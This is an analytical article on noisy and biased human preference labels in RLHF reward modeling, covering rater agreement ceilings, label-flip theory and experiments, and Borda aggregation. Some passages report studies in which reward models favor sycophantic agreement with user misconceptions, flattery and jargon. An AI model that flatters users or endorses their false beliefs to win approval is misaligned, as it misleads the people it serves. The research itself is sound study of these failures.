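Bai and colleagues report that Anthropic's crowdworkers often chose replies with dead links. Clicking the links would have exposed the problem, so the crowdworkers probably weren't checking them. Paying them to check links might fix this particular error.

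In another of the paper's examples, about an election, the reward model strongly favored a polished but inaccurate answer over one that admitted ignorance. One example doesn't show how common this is, but the 14-point penalty for uncertainty or deflection in the same data suggests a wider pattern. The penalty also fits the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, in which raters missed more errors in assertive answers. However, it covers evasive replies, which should lose, as well as honest admissions of ignorance.

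Larger models trained on Anthropic's preference data did better on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, so the labels did not reward falsehood overall. Bai and colleagues say that honesty was not their main focus, and that other techniques may teach it more efficiently than human feedback alone.

Sharma and colleagues tested how persuasive a false answer can be. They wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions and asked for comments. They instructed a language model to agree with the user, generated 4,096 answers to each prompt, and kept the one that an earlier reward model scored highest. They compared it with two truthful answers, one that only corrected the user and one that also explained the mistake.

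The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the false answer above the bare correction 95% of the time. This is close to a worst case, because the false answer was the most convincing of thousands and the correction gave no reasons. The explained correction usually scored higher than the false answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the false answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

Similarly, crowdworkers usually preferred the correction that came with an explanation, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Because they had no internet access and were judging replies to someone else's mistaken belief, their errors are better evidence that a convincing argument can mislead raters than that raters enjoy being agreed with.

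The reward model was also poor at filtering out false answers. For the hardest misconceptions, the researchers used it to pick the best of 4,096 answers from the model instructed to agree. About 75% of its picks endorsed the misconception, compared with about 25% for a perfect judge. Asking for truthful answers at the start of the conversation improved its picks somewhat, so it could evidently distinguish true answers from false ones better than its ordinary scores showed.

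### Where reward models and people part ways

A reward model can also score answers higher for features that people dislike. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five features: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite an answer to add one feature, then rewrite the result to remove it, so that both versions in each pair were rewrites. For each feature, they collected three people's judgments on each of 100 pairs and compared the majority verdict with the scores of four reward models.

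The reward models and people largely agreed on lists. On jargon and vagueness, the reward models contradicted the human majority more than half the time, usually by favoring the version with more of the feature. Across all five features, having more of the feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models'.

The paper's headline figure, that models disagree with people in about 40% of cases, probably overstates the problem. People could call a tie, which the calculation counts as a vote against the rewritten version. People also split about evenly on flattery, so even a good reward model would disagree with the majority in many close cases. The reward models chose the flattering version slightly less often than people did. AI judges chose it 75% to 85% of the time, which is more worrying now that AI models do much of the labelling.

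To find out why the reward models favored jargon, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the models' training data, which combines several preference datasets. When only one answer used jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. For lists, the figure was 65.5%. The researchers suggest that reward models amplify such small imbalances.

That may be true, but the test counts only how often the reward model scores the jargon version higher, not by how much. If two answers differ only in jargon, a reward model that had learned the 54.4% preference perfectly would give the jargon version a margin of 0.18. It would score that version higher every time without having exaggerated the preference. Even a small margin decides the winner in best-of-N when the answers are otherwise equal.

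People disliked answers rewritten to add jargon, although answers with jargon won slightly more often in the training data. Raters were probably rewarding the expert content that often comes with technical terms in ordinary answers, and the rewriting added the terms without that content. People could tell the difference, but the reward models had learned to reward the terms themselves.

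## What theory says about the ceiling

Disagreement among raters puts a ceiling on a reward model's test score. There is a separate limit on what the model can learn about quality, which depends on whether the raters' errors are random or shared.

### The highest possible test score

If a share p of raters prefers the first of two answers, two raters picked at random agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². A reward model that favors the answer most raters prefer matches a random rater with probability max(p, 1 − p), which is the highest probability any model can reach.

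When raters split 70 to 30 on a comparison, the best possible model always picks the majority's choice and so matches a randomly chosen rater 70% of the time. Two randomly chosen raters agree with each other only 58% of the time, because each sometimes sides with the minority.

Over a whole dataset, the ceiling depends on how disagreement varies from pair to pair. InstructGPT's screened raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and two very different datasets could produce that figure:

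- Raters are unanimous on 45.2% of pairs and evenly split on the rest. The best model gets all the unanimous pairs right and half of the others, so it scores 72.6%.
- Every pair splits raters 83.6 to 16.4. The best model scores 83.6%.

Any other dataset with the same agreement rate g falls between these two:

g ≤ accuracy ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2g − 1)) / 2

The lower bound holds because max(p, 1 − p) is never smaller than p² + (1 − p)². The upper bound is the ceiling for a single pair, written in terms of that pair's agreement rate. Its curve flattens as agreement rises, so for a given average agreement rate, variation between pairs can only lower the average ceiling. These bounds are a new calculation from the definitions, not a published result. They assume no ties and raters drawn independently from one population.

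*TripScore* (2025), a project on travel planning, makes a similar calculation for labels with three options. It assumes that raters are equally reliable on every item, which corresponds to the upper bound. Under this assumption, raters who agree 71.7% of the time would each pick the right option 83.9% of the time. The assumption also predicts that three raters should all agree on about 59% of items, which matches the observed rate.

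That check doesn't work with only two options, because the chance that three raters all agree is (3g − 1)/2 however the disagreement varies between pairs. Four raters per pair would help only a little. At 72.6% agreement, all four would agree on 52% of pairs in the first dataset above and 49% in the second, so telling the two datasets apart would take thousands of pairs.

*TASTE* (2026) reports two ceilings based on five designers' votes on each pair of AI-generated graphic designs. The first, 74.1%, is the average share of votes that went to the winning design. The second, 76.7%, is the score of a model that is always right on clear majorities and guesses on split votes. If "split" means three to two, the two figures imply that about 17% of pairs were unanimous, 36% went four to one and 47% went three to two.

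Two designers therefore agreed on about 57.5% of pairs, which puts the ceiling for predicting a single designer between 57.5% and 69%. The ceiling is probably near the top of that range. If designers split 69% to 31% on every pair, the three shares would be 16%, 39% and 45%, close to the observed shares, whereas a mix of unanimous and evenly split pairs would give 20%, 27% and 53%.

Neither of the published figures is really a ceiling. The first measure compares each vote with a majority that includes it, so five people flipping coins would score 69%. A model that always picked the design favored by 69% of designers would match the majority of five on a little over 80% of pairs. That exceeds 78%, the accuracy above which *TASTE* warns that a result is suspect and may mean that test answers leaked into training.

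### Agreement between raters is not the ceiling

Researchers often treat the agreement rate as the highest accuracy a model could achieve. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls its experts' 71.4% agreement a practical upper bound. Its labels are majority votes of at least three experts, which are easier to predict than one expert's choice. By the reasoning above, a model that always picked the report most experts prefer would match between 71.4% and 92% of three-person votes.

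Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, used simulations to test whether a model can agree with annotators more than they agree with each other. Two simulated annotators assigned items to two classes, with a probability that depended on one number per item. Each labelled half of the data used to train a model. The model's kappa with the annotators averaged about 0.35, while the annotators' kappa with each other averaged 0.16. With two balanced classes, these values correspond to roughly 67.5% and 58% agreement, and 67.5% is also the highest score possible in this set-up.

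The model kept its advantage under a broad range of conditions, including when the annotators had different thresholds. It fell behind when annotators relied heavily on a second number that the model wasn't given. Reward models may have the same problem, for example if raters know facts that the model lacks.

InstructGPT's figures fit the claim but don't support it much. Its reward models scored 69.6% on unseen raters, three points below the agreement rate. They had only those three points left to gain if the agreement rate was the ceiling, but the ceiling could be as high as 83.6%, which would have left them 14.

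Anthropic's figures are harder to reconcile with it. On about 320 pairs, its largest reward model agreed with both researchers and crowdworkers more often than they agreed with each other. On a larger set of helpfulness labels, a reward model trained by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, matched 72.6% of crowdworkers' choices. (It is a coincidence that this equals InstructGPT's agreement rate.)

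This isn't a conclusive refutation, because the relevant agreement is between crowdworkers, which can't be measured with only one rater per prompt. The two tests also used different pairs. But Bai and colleagues found that accuracy was still rising roughly in line with the logarithms of the number of labels and the model's size. If the reward model had been close to its ceiling, those gains would have been shrinking.

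An AI judge can also agree with people more than they agree with each other. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people and an AI judge scored 168 images. The judge's weighted kappa with each person was between 0.53 and 0.58, and the average between two people was 0.53. The judge's kappa with the majority verdict of all four was 0.73, higher than for any two people. The 0.73 exaggerates the judge's advantage because a consensus is easier to match than an individual, but the comparisons with each person don't have that problem.

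### From matching raters to being right

All of these ceilings concern how well a model predicts people, which is different from how accurate the labels are against an outside standard. If raters agree 72.6% of the time, average label accuracy can't exceed 83.6%. It would reach that limit if raters split 83.6 to 16.4 on every pair and the majority were always right. If the majority were always wrong, the same labels would be 16.4% accurate.

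*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) derives a looser limit that works for any number of options. It assumes that when one annotator is right, another is at least as likely as usual to be right. The annotators' average accuracy is then at most the square root of their agreement rate, or about 85% for InstructGPT's raters.

They also give a condition under which a model's true accuracy is at least as high as its agreement with people's combined labels. With two options, the model must be right at least half the time on the items where the combined labels are wrong. On this basis, they argue that some models for judging sentiment and logical inference were already more accurate than the average person who labelled the data.

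A reward model is likely to fail this condition where its raters share a bias, because it learned from them. Suppose the majority verdict is wrong on 20% of pairs, and a reward model reproduces the verdict 95% of the time, whether the verdict is right or wrong. Its test score is 95%, but by the outside standard it is right on 77% of pairs (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05).

### What random flips cost

Suppose that a share p of raters prefers an answer, and that each label flips at random with probability e. The recorded share is

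p′ = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p), so p′ − 1/2 = (1 − 2e)(p − 1/2)

Every preference shrinks towards 50% by the same factor, 1 − 2e. It never changes direction as long as fewer than half the labels flip. But a smaller preference is harder to detect. The sampling error of a vote share falls with the square root of the number of labels, so getting the same precision takes about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many:

| Flip rate | Preference shrinks to | Labels needed |
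|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% of its size | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 60% | 2.8 times |
| 25% | 50% | 4 times |
| 30% | 40% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 20% | 25 times |
| 45% | 10% | 100 times |

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, prove a guarantee with the same cost. They study direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the labels without a separate reward model, though they say that their approach extends to reward models. Their bound on how far the trained policy falls short of the best one is proportional to

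1/(1 − 2e) × √(d / n)

where n is the number of labels and d the number of parameters the method has to learn. Keeping the bound fixed as flips become more common means multiplying n by 1/(1 − 2e)².

Flips also shrink reward margins, by different proportions. With a flip rate of 20%, even a unanimous preference shows up as 80-20, so no margin can exceed 1.39. Chowdhury and colleagues correct for this by changing the loss. When the flip rate is 25%, each label counts as 1.5 votes for the chosen answer and minus 0.5 for the other. If 100 raters all prefer the first answer and 25 labels flip, the corrected count is 75 × 1.5 − 25 × 0.5 = 100 votes for the first answer and 25 × 1.5 − 75 × 0.5 = 0 for the second.

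The correction restores the right average, but the result still varies more from sample to sample than it would with clean labels, so the extra data is necessary. The correction also requires the flip rate, which nobody knows for real labels, so Chowdhury and colleagues choose the value that works best on held-out data.

### When noise varies between pairs

Real raters make more mistakes on close pairs than on easy ones. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, therefore analyze two kinds of noise. In one, every label has the same chance of flipping. In the other, the chance of a correct label depends on the true reward margin:

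P(better answer chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^(−margin/ω))

Here e is the mathematical constant, and a larger ω means raters are less certain. Raising ω from 1 to 2 halves every margin but leaves the ranking of answers unchanged. The chance that a rater prefers the higher-scoring answer drops from 73% to 62% for a pair with a margin of 1, and from 95% to 82% for a pair with a margin of 3.

Im and Li ask how often a model trained on such labels would rank new pairs wrongly. They simplify the problem to two kinds of prompt, each with its own correct one-word response. Prompts of each kind form a cluster inside the model, and training finds a boundary between the two clusters. Flipped labels make that boundary less certain.

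If the clusters are tight and far apart, the error rate stays close to zero until the flip rate gets near 50%. The number of labels needed grows at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2e)²), ignoring logarithmic factors, where e is again the flip rate and γ measures how tight the clusters are. The flip rate has the same effect as in the table above, but looser clusters also require more labels, with four times as many needed when γ is halved. Nearly the same results hold for the noise that depends on the margin.

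Im and Li also trained Llama models on statements about an AI's behavior, flipping up to half of the labels. Statements about willingness to make "acausal trades" formed well-separated clusters, and accuracy on them held up to a higher flip rate than accuracy on statements about removing safety precautions, whose clusters were closer together. For the safety statements, the separation was 3.3 in a model with 3 billion parameters, 5.1 in one with 8 billion, and 7.2 in a version of the larger model already trained to follow instructions. When labels were flipped, accuracy held up best in that last version and worst in the smallest model.

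So the same noisy labels can be good enough for one model but not for another. This is encouraging for today's larger models, though the theory covers a much simpler task than comparing long answers.

Im and Li cite estimates that more than a quarter of the labels in Anthropic's data are noise. If a quarter of the labels were flipped at random, the roughly 140,000 comparisons that Bai and colleagues used for most of their experiments would be about as useful as 35,000 correctly labeled ones. Much of the money spent on labeling would be wasted, but there would still be plenty of data to learn from.

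If flip rates differ between pairs, Im and Li expect their result to hold with the average rate. That is reasonable only if flips are unrelated to the content of the answers. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong on most pairs, but 60% are wrong on the one pair in 20 that includes a confident mistake. The average flip rate is 12.5%, which should require less than twice as many labels. But most labels on the pairs with a confident mistake would still favor the wrong answer, however much data was collected.

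### When a majority vote helps

Majority voting has the same strengths and weaknesses. If three independent raters are each right with probability a, the majority is right with probability 3a² − 2a³. The table shows the results for raters who are right 83.6% of the time, the highest accuracy consistent with InstructGPT's agreement rate, and for raters who fall for a confident mistake 60% of the time.

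| Raters per pair | Majority is right, careless raters | Majority is right, misled raters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.6% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 92.8% | 35.2% |
| 5 | 96.6% | 31.7% |
| 11 | 99.6% | 24.7% |
| 101 | almost 100% | about 2% |

If three raters each independently pick the wrong answer 60% of the time, their majority vote is wrong 64.8% of the time, and adding enough raters makes the error nearly certain. The Marquis de Condorcet proved the general result in 1785: a larger jury is more likely to reach the right verdict if each member is right more than half the time, and less likely if each is right less than half the time.

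Real datasets probably contain both kinds of pair, so overall label accuracy can rise while accuracy on one kind falls. Suppose 10% of pairs contain a confident mistake and raters are merely careless on the rest. Moving from one rater to three then raises overall accuracy from 79% to 87%, but lowers accuracy on the pairs with a confident mistake from 40% to 35%.

Even when errors are careless, training a reward model takes fewer clicks with single labels than with voting. At an error rate of 16.4%, single labels require 2.2 times as many clicks as perfect ones would. Voting among three raters lowers the error rate to 7.2%, so only 1.4 times as many labels are needed, but each label takes three clicks, which brings the total to 4.1 times as many clicks. If new pairs are easy to generate, it is better to use the clicks on more pairs, which supports InstructGPT's choice of one rater for most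 comparisons. Voting is more useful in a test set, where errors directly lower the measured score.

### What happens when raters really disagree

When raters have different preferences, a reward model that gives each answer one score cannot match them all. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of beating the other answers. The theorem assumes unlimited labels, equally frequent comparisons between all answers, and a model that can give each answer any score.

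*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that the best-fitting scores rank answers in the same order as their actual win rates. At the best fit, the gradients on each answer's score cancel, which happens when its average predicted win rate equals its average actual win rate. Since a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, the two orders must match.

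Return to the question of why the sky is blue, and correct the exponent in the technical answer so that the choice is a matter of taste. Suppose that 60% of raters are students and 40% are parents, and that there are four answers: the technical one, the plain one, a mixed one that explains the technical term simply, and a clumsier wording of the mixed one. From best to worst, the groups rank them as follows:

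- Students: technical, mixed, clumsy mixed, plain.
- Parents: plain, mixed, clumsy mixed, technical.

The table shows how often the answer in each row beats the one in each column:

| | Technical | Mixed | Clumsy mixed | Plain | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Mixed | 40% | | 100% | 60% | 67% |
| Clumsy mixed | 40% | 0% | | 60% | 33% |
| Plain | 40% | 40% | 40% | | 40% |

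The reward model ranks the mixed answer first, although it is neither group's favorite and 60% of raters prefer the technical one. Its full ranking matches neither the students' ranking nor the parents'. If students care more about the choice than parents do, the technical answer can also have the highest average value, but it still ranks second in the pooled labels.

A compromise may be a good outcome if everyone has to get the same answer. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count favors broadly acceptable answers, and that its critics complain that it rewards blandness. The mixed answer's win here is harder to defend because it depends on including the clumsy version, which everyone considers worse than the mixed one. Without the clumsy version, the technical answer would win with a Borda count of 60%, against 50% for the mixed one.

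This could easily happen in practice, because language models often produce many versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates, but the correction requires a measure of how similar two answers are.

Random flips, by contrast, change every Borda count B to e + (1 − 2e)B, where e is the flip rate, so the ranking stays the same.

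Taking a majority vote on each pair before training changes the ranking. The reward model then ranks answers by how many of the others they beat (the Copeland rule). In the example, the technical answer beats all three others, the mixed answer beats two, the clumsy answer beats one, and the plain answer beats none. This is exactly the students' ranking, and the parents' preferences disappear from the data. Voting to remove random error can therefore also remove a minority's preferences.

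### What comparisons can't record

A preference label doesn't show how much the choice matters to the rater. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions and could mention the Pell Grant, which helps students from poorer families pay for college. Suppose 80% of its users are well off and lose one unit of value from reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain ten. Mentioning it is worth 1.2 units on average, but 80% of the labels favor leaving it out, which produces a reward margin of 1.39 in the wrong direction.

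There is a proof that no method can always recover average values from comparisons like these, even with unlimited labels. The ranking is still correct if each rater's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. Careless misjudgments might meet that condition, but differences of opinion usually won't, because some answers divide people much more than others.

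Combining labels collected under different instructions can cause the same problem as combining labels from people with different opinions. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on the helpful half of Anthropic's data, the harmless half, and both together. They tested them on pairs in which one response was safe and the other complied with a prompt designed to get around the model's safety training. The helpful-only model scored the unsafe response higher in 52.4% of pairs, the harmless-only model in 3.7%, and the combined model in 25.1%. The combined model was also less accurate on helpfulness labels than the helpful-only model, at 68.2% compared with 72.6%.

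They also trained a model that predicts a range of scores for each response. Judging responses by the low end of that range penalizes those that the two sets of instructions would score differently. This cut the share of unsafe choices from 32.1% to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%.

A reward model can get even a unanimous preference wrong. The Borda result assumes that each answer's score can be set independently, but a real model uses the same parameters to score every answer. If a model could measure only length, and longer answers usually won, it would score the longer answer higher even on a pair where everyone preferred the shorter one. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that such failures can occur with many standard training methods when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. More labels of the same kind wouldn't help, though a more flexible model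 might.

Recording several choices by the same person helps when raters genuinely disagree. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that pairwise choices alone can't identify the different types of rater in a mixed group and that rankings of at least three answers are necessary. Halpern and colleagues cite work in which two comparisons per rater are enough under mild conditions.

If raters split evenly between a technical and a plain answer, one choice from each rater can't show whether they are indifferent or hold firm, opposite preferences. A second choice from each rater on a similar pair can, because indifferent raters will switch styles about half the time. This works only if the dataset records which rater made each choice.

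## Experiments that corrupt, filter or improve the labels

Nobody knows how many labels in a real dataset are wrong, but researchers can add errors and measure the effect on the reward model. Most experiments flip a random share of the labels. The results roughly match the theory that a lot of random error leaves rankings mostly intact but shrinks reward margins. Methods for repairing labels also work best against random error, and several would worsen a bias that annotators share.

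### Reversing labels at random

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped labels in four public preference datasets and trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on each. They report that performance held up until they had flipped 30% to 40% of the labels.

Their detailed figures are less reassuring. With 30% of labels flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. These percentages understate the loss because guessing already scores 50%. If a model's best accuracy is 70%, keeping 90% of it means scoring 63%, which loses 7 of the model's 20-point lead over guessing. The largest loss was on Anthropic's data, where a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model kept only 79%. The chat version kept 93%, possibly because its earlier training had included part of that data.

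The models also became less confident as the flip rate rose, and the probability they gave to the preferred answer moved towards 50%. A reward model should respond this way, since at a flip rate of 30% no margin can exceed 0.85. On one dataset, where the models trained on the original labels had been overconfident, the flips brought the predicted probabilities closer to the actual frequencies and cut the average error from 0.183 to 0.086.

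Predictions moved towards 50% fastest for Anthropic's data and Chatbot Arena votes. Shen and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's labels contained more errors to begin with. That may be right, but closely matched answers or disagreement about which answer is better would have the same effect.

Wu trained two reward models, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion, and measured their accuracy and margins on Anthropic's data. The smaller model's accuracy fell by 0.9 points at a flip rate of 10%, by 2.5 points at 20% and by 4.5 points at 30%. It was still above 61% at that rate and reached chance only at 50%. The average margin shrank much sooner, halving at a flip rate of 16.3% for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one, according to Wu's fitted curves.

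Much of the loss of margin is correct learning, although Wu treats it as hidden damage that the usual accuracy check doesn't detect. A flip rate of 25% halves the lead of every majority, so an ideal reward model would lose at least half its margin by that point. The larger model's 32.6% is therefore surprisingly high, but the estimate is rough because Wu trained that model only three times at each of five flip rates. Halving every margin doesn't change which answer wins in best-of-N. In reinforcement learning, it has the same effect as doubling the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting policy, which engineers can offset by lowering that weight.

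Changes in the model's rankings matter more than changes in its accuracy. At a flip rate of 10%, the smaller model ranked 11% of the test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels. Accuracy barely moved because most of these changes cancelled out. About 6% of pairs went from matching the rater's label to contradicting it, and about 5% went the other way. At a flip rate of 30%, the rankings differed on 20% of pairs. Some of these differences may be ordinary variation between training runs.

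When labels were flipped at random, the share of pairs that the model ranked correctly with high confidence fell from 39% to almost zero at a flip rate of 50%. Unlike a shared bias, random flips did not increase the share it ranked wrongly with high confidence.

The scores also came to depend more on length. The Pearson correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 at a flip rate of 30%. This fits the finding by Singhal and colleagues that length is easy to learn. Wu's main comparison shows a larger rise, from 0.16 to 0.39 at a flip rate of 50%, but it compares a Pearson correlation with a rank correlation. The Pearson correlation at 50% is 0.15. Labels flipped half the time can't teach a preference for length, so any correlation at that rate must come from the language model that training started from, or from chance.

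All of these experiments flipped labels in data that already contained errors. Wu estimates the existing error rate at 10% to 15%, based on the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers, but that looks low. If the two groups were equally reliable and made independent errors, 63% agreement would mean that about 24% of the labels were wrong. Flipping 30% of such labels would leave about 40% wrong.

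### Best-of-N with a corrupted reward model

Wu tested whether the corrupted reward models still picked good answers by drawing 64 answers to each of 200 prompts from a small language model. Each reward model chose the best of N answers, for N from 1 to 64, and the reward model trained on the original labels scored the choices. When the choosing model was also trained on the original labels, the gain over a random answer was 0.335. The gain shrank as the flip rate rose, and at 50% it was effectively zero.

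The judge in this test had learned from the original labels, including any bias in them. The experiment therefore measures how far the corrupted models departed from the original model. People might have ranked the answers differently.

The scores of the chosen responses rose with N for every reward model, including those trained with half the labels flipped. Wu calls this an illusion of optimization. Any scoring method would produce it, even random numbers, because the highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the first one. A rising reward during best-of-N therefore doesn't show whether the reward model works.

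### Close pairs and clear pairs

Real labeling errors are probably more common on close pairs, so Wu also reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins and, in a separate version, the 30% with the largest. Reversing the close pairs erased nearly all of what the models had learned. The smaller model ranked 40% of test pairs differently from the original model, almost as many as with 50% random flips. Reversing the clear pairs changed only 23% of the rankings.

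This result is strange because reversing the labels on clear pairs should do more harm than reversing them on close pairs. Suppose 55% of raters would choose the better answer in a close pair and 95% would in a clear one. Reversing all the labels lowers those shares to 45% and 5%. Wu argues that close pairs supply a disproportionate share of the learning signal. With correct labels that is true late in training, because a clear pair that the model already ranks correctly has a small gradient. But if that pair's label is reversed, it has a large gradient in the wrong direction. The experiment needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it.

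Random errors seem to do less harm when they are concentrated on close pairs. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human raters. It scored 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 300,000 pairs. The researchers made one set of labels by always choosing the higher-scoring answer. They made a second set by drawing each label at random with the Bradley-Terry probability, so pairs with similar scores often got the wrong label and pairs with very different scores rarely did. The two sets differed on 33.6% of the labels.

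They then trained much smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 labels, used them for best-of-N, and measured the improvement by the large model's scores. With the noiseless labels, the best improvement followed a simple curve:

improvement = a + b × √(log M)

where M is the number of labels, and a and b are constants fitted to the results. The curve explained 99% of the variation for the two smallest models. With noisy labels it explained 95% to 96%, so the general pattern survived.

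The noise was milder than Wu's targeted flips because each noisy label was still more likely than not to favor the better answer, whereas Wu reversed every label in the chosen group. The noise also followed exactly the assumption built into the reward model, and the raters shared no bias relative to the standard. Human labels are unlikely to meet both conditions.

Even so, the curve suggests that collecting more labels is unlikely to solve the problem. According to the formula, doubling the largest dataset from 300,000 labels to 600,000 would add only about 9% as much improvement as the increase from 600 to 300,000 did. Shen and colleagues also found that larger datasets often failed to help, and sometimes hurt, on tasks that differed from the training data. On safety questions, 10,000 labels from a dataset about safety worked better than 140,000 from Anthropic's data.

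### Random labels and flipped labels

Some experiments replace labels with random ones instead of reversing them, so the same percentage reverses fewer labels. With two options, a random label matches the original half the time, so replacing 50% of labels reverses only 25% of them. Reversing 50% of labels at random would leave no information.

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replaced labels in NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 data, where labels run from −3 to 3. They tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one is meant to be clearly better. The middle column gives the flip rate that would weaken preferences as much as the replacement does.

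| Labels replaced at random | Equivalent flip rate | RewardBench average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 12.5% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 25% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 50% | 53.2% |

The reward model still scored 72% when three-quarters of its labels were random. About half of random labels are correct by chance, so this is equivalent to flipping about 37.5% of all the labels. In other experiments, reward models also kept a good part of the ranking at similar flip rates.

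In a second test, Afsharrad and colleagues moved labels by one step on the scale and found that even moving all of them hardly changed the results. They conclude that their method copes with systematic errors. But each label was equally likely to move up or down, so the errors had no common direction, and the test didn't measure the effect of a bias that raters share. A single step also can't reverse a preference, since a label of 1 becomes either 0 or 2.

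The paper mainly aims to use the strength of each preference, which ordinary training discards. Its method made 282 errors on RewardBench, compared with 433 for standard Bradley-Terry training, and the average margin on wrongly ranked pairs was 87% smaller. Part of that reduction may come from the method producing smaller scores in general, so the error count is better evidence of an improvement.

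### Pooling labels and weighting raters

The most obvious way to improve labels is to ask more people. In early work on summarization, Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the most common choice of three raters increased agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

If each rater had independently matched the researchers 72% of the time on every pair, the majority of three would have matched them 81% of the time. The actual gain was smaller, which suggests that raters often made mistakes on the same pairs, or that some of the disagreement came from the researchers' own mistakes. Pooling raters doesn't correct either kind of error. The researchers usually collected one label per pair so that they could cover more pairs.

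They also tried removing bad labels. Leaving out the raters who agreed least with the others did not help. Leaving out the labels that raters had marked with lower confidence made the reward model less accurate, so these labels were still useful, though less so than the others. The researchers did filter the labels they used to choose between reward models, keeping only those marked with enough confidence to match the researchers' own judgment about 80% of the time.

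Discarding weak labels can backfire because they still add information. In theory, if errors are random, a label's value is proportional to (1 − 2e)², where e is the error rate. A rater who is right 85% of the time contributes 0.49 per label on this scale, and one who is right 65% of the time contributes 0.09, less than a fifth as much.

A better approach is to keep every rater and give the reliable ones more weight. If raters make independent errors and their accuracy is known, the best weight for each is the log-odds of being right, which is 1.73 for the stronger rater and 0.62 for the weaker one. The stronger rater would then outvote two weaker ones but not three.

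In practice, researchers have to estimate the accuracy from the labels. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, ICML 2026) estimates how reliable each rater is, infers the most likely correct label, and then gives more weight to pairs with a strong consensus. It reports better results than widely used training methods.

Without an outside standard, though, "reliable" can only mean agreeing with the pattern in everyone else's labels. Raters who notice a persuasive mistake that fools the majority will look unreliable, and so will raters with unusual tastes. Weighting also requires a record of who gave each label and enough overlap between raters to compare them. Anthropic's public data has one rater per prompt, so it lacks that overlap.

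### A loss that allows for flipped labels

Another approach leaves the labels alone and changes the loss, as in the correction by Chowdhury and colleagues. Suppose a share e of labels is reversed at random. For a given pair, let C be the loss if the label is correct and W the loss if it is wrong. The corrected loss takes four steps:

1. The average loss on the recorded labels is (1 − e)C + eW. Training therefore also rewards the model for fitting the wrong labels.
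2. If every recorded label is reversed, the average loss becomes (1 − e)W + eC.
3. Multiply the average from step 1 by 1 − e and the average from step 2 by e, then subtract. The terms with W cancel, leaving (1 − 2e)C.
4. Divide by 1 − 2e to get C, the loss that correct labels would have given.

So the formula for a single label is

corrected loss = [(1 − e) × loss on the recorded label − e × loss on the reversed label] / (1 − 2e)

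With e at 25%, this gives the familiar weights of 1.5 and −0.5.

The correction fails when the error rate varies with the content of the answers. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove that the split in step 1 still holds if e differs for every example, but the engineer then needs to know each example's e.

In the earlier example, e averages 12.5% but is 60% on pairs with a confident mistake. On those pairs, the corrected loss treats the 60% as a real majority diluted by random errors, so it raises the wrong answer's share from 60% to 63%. The same formula would give the right answer if the engineer knew that e was 60% there, but anyone who knows that most raters are wrong about a pair already knows which answer is better.

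### Letting reward models judge the labels

Several methods use reward models to estimate which labels are wrong. In *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on Anthropic's data, changing only the order of the examples. They defined each pair's preference strength as the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's score, averaged over the ten models.

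The strength was below zero for about 25% of pairs, meaning that the models on average scored the rejected answer higher, even though they had been trained on those labels. In one example, someone asked how to study efficiently for a test. The chosen answer was "That's a tough one", and the rejected one was a paragraph of reasonable advice. The strength was −5.86, and most people would probably also prefer the rejected answer.

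The researchers checked the method by asking GPT-4 to label pairs that the reward models had not trained on. They sorted these pairs by strength into groups of 500. The original label matched GPT-4's choice for 95.6% of pairs in the strongest group, 54.4% in the group closest to zero, and 16.4% in the weakest (most negative) group. This is good evidence that many of the weakest pairs are mislabeled, although GPT-4 may share some of the reward models' biases, such as favoring longer answers.

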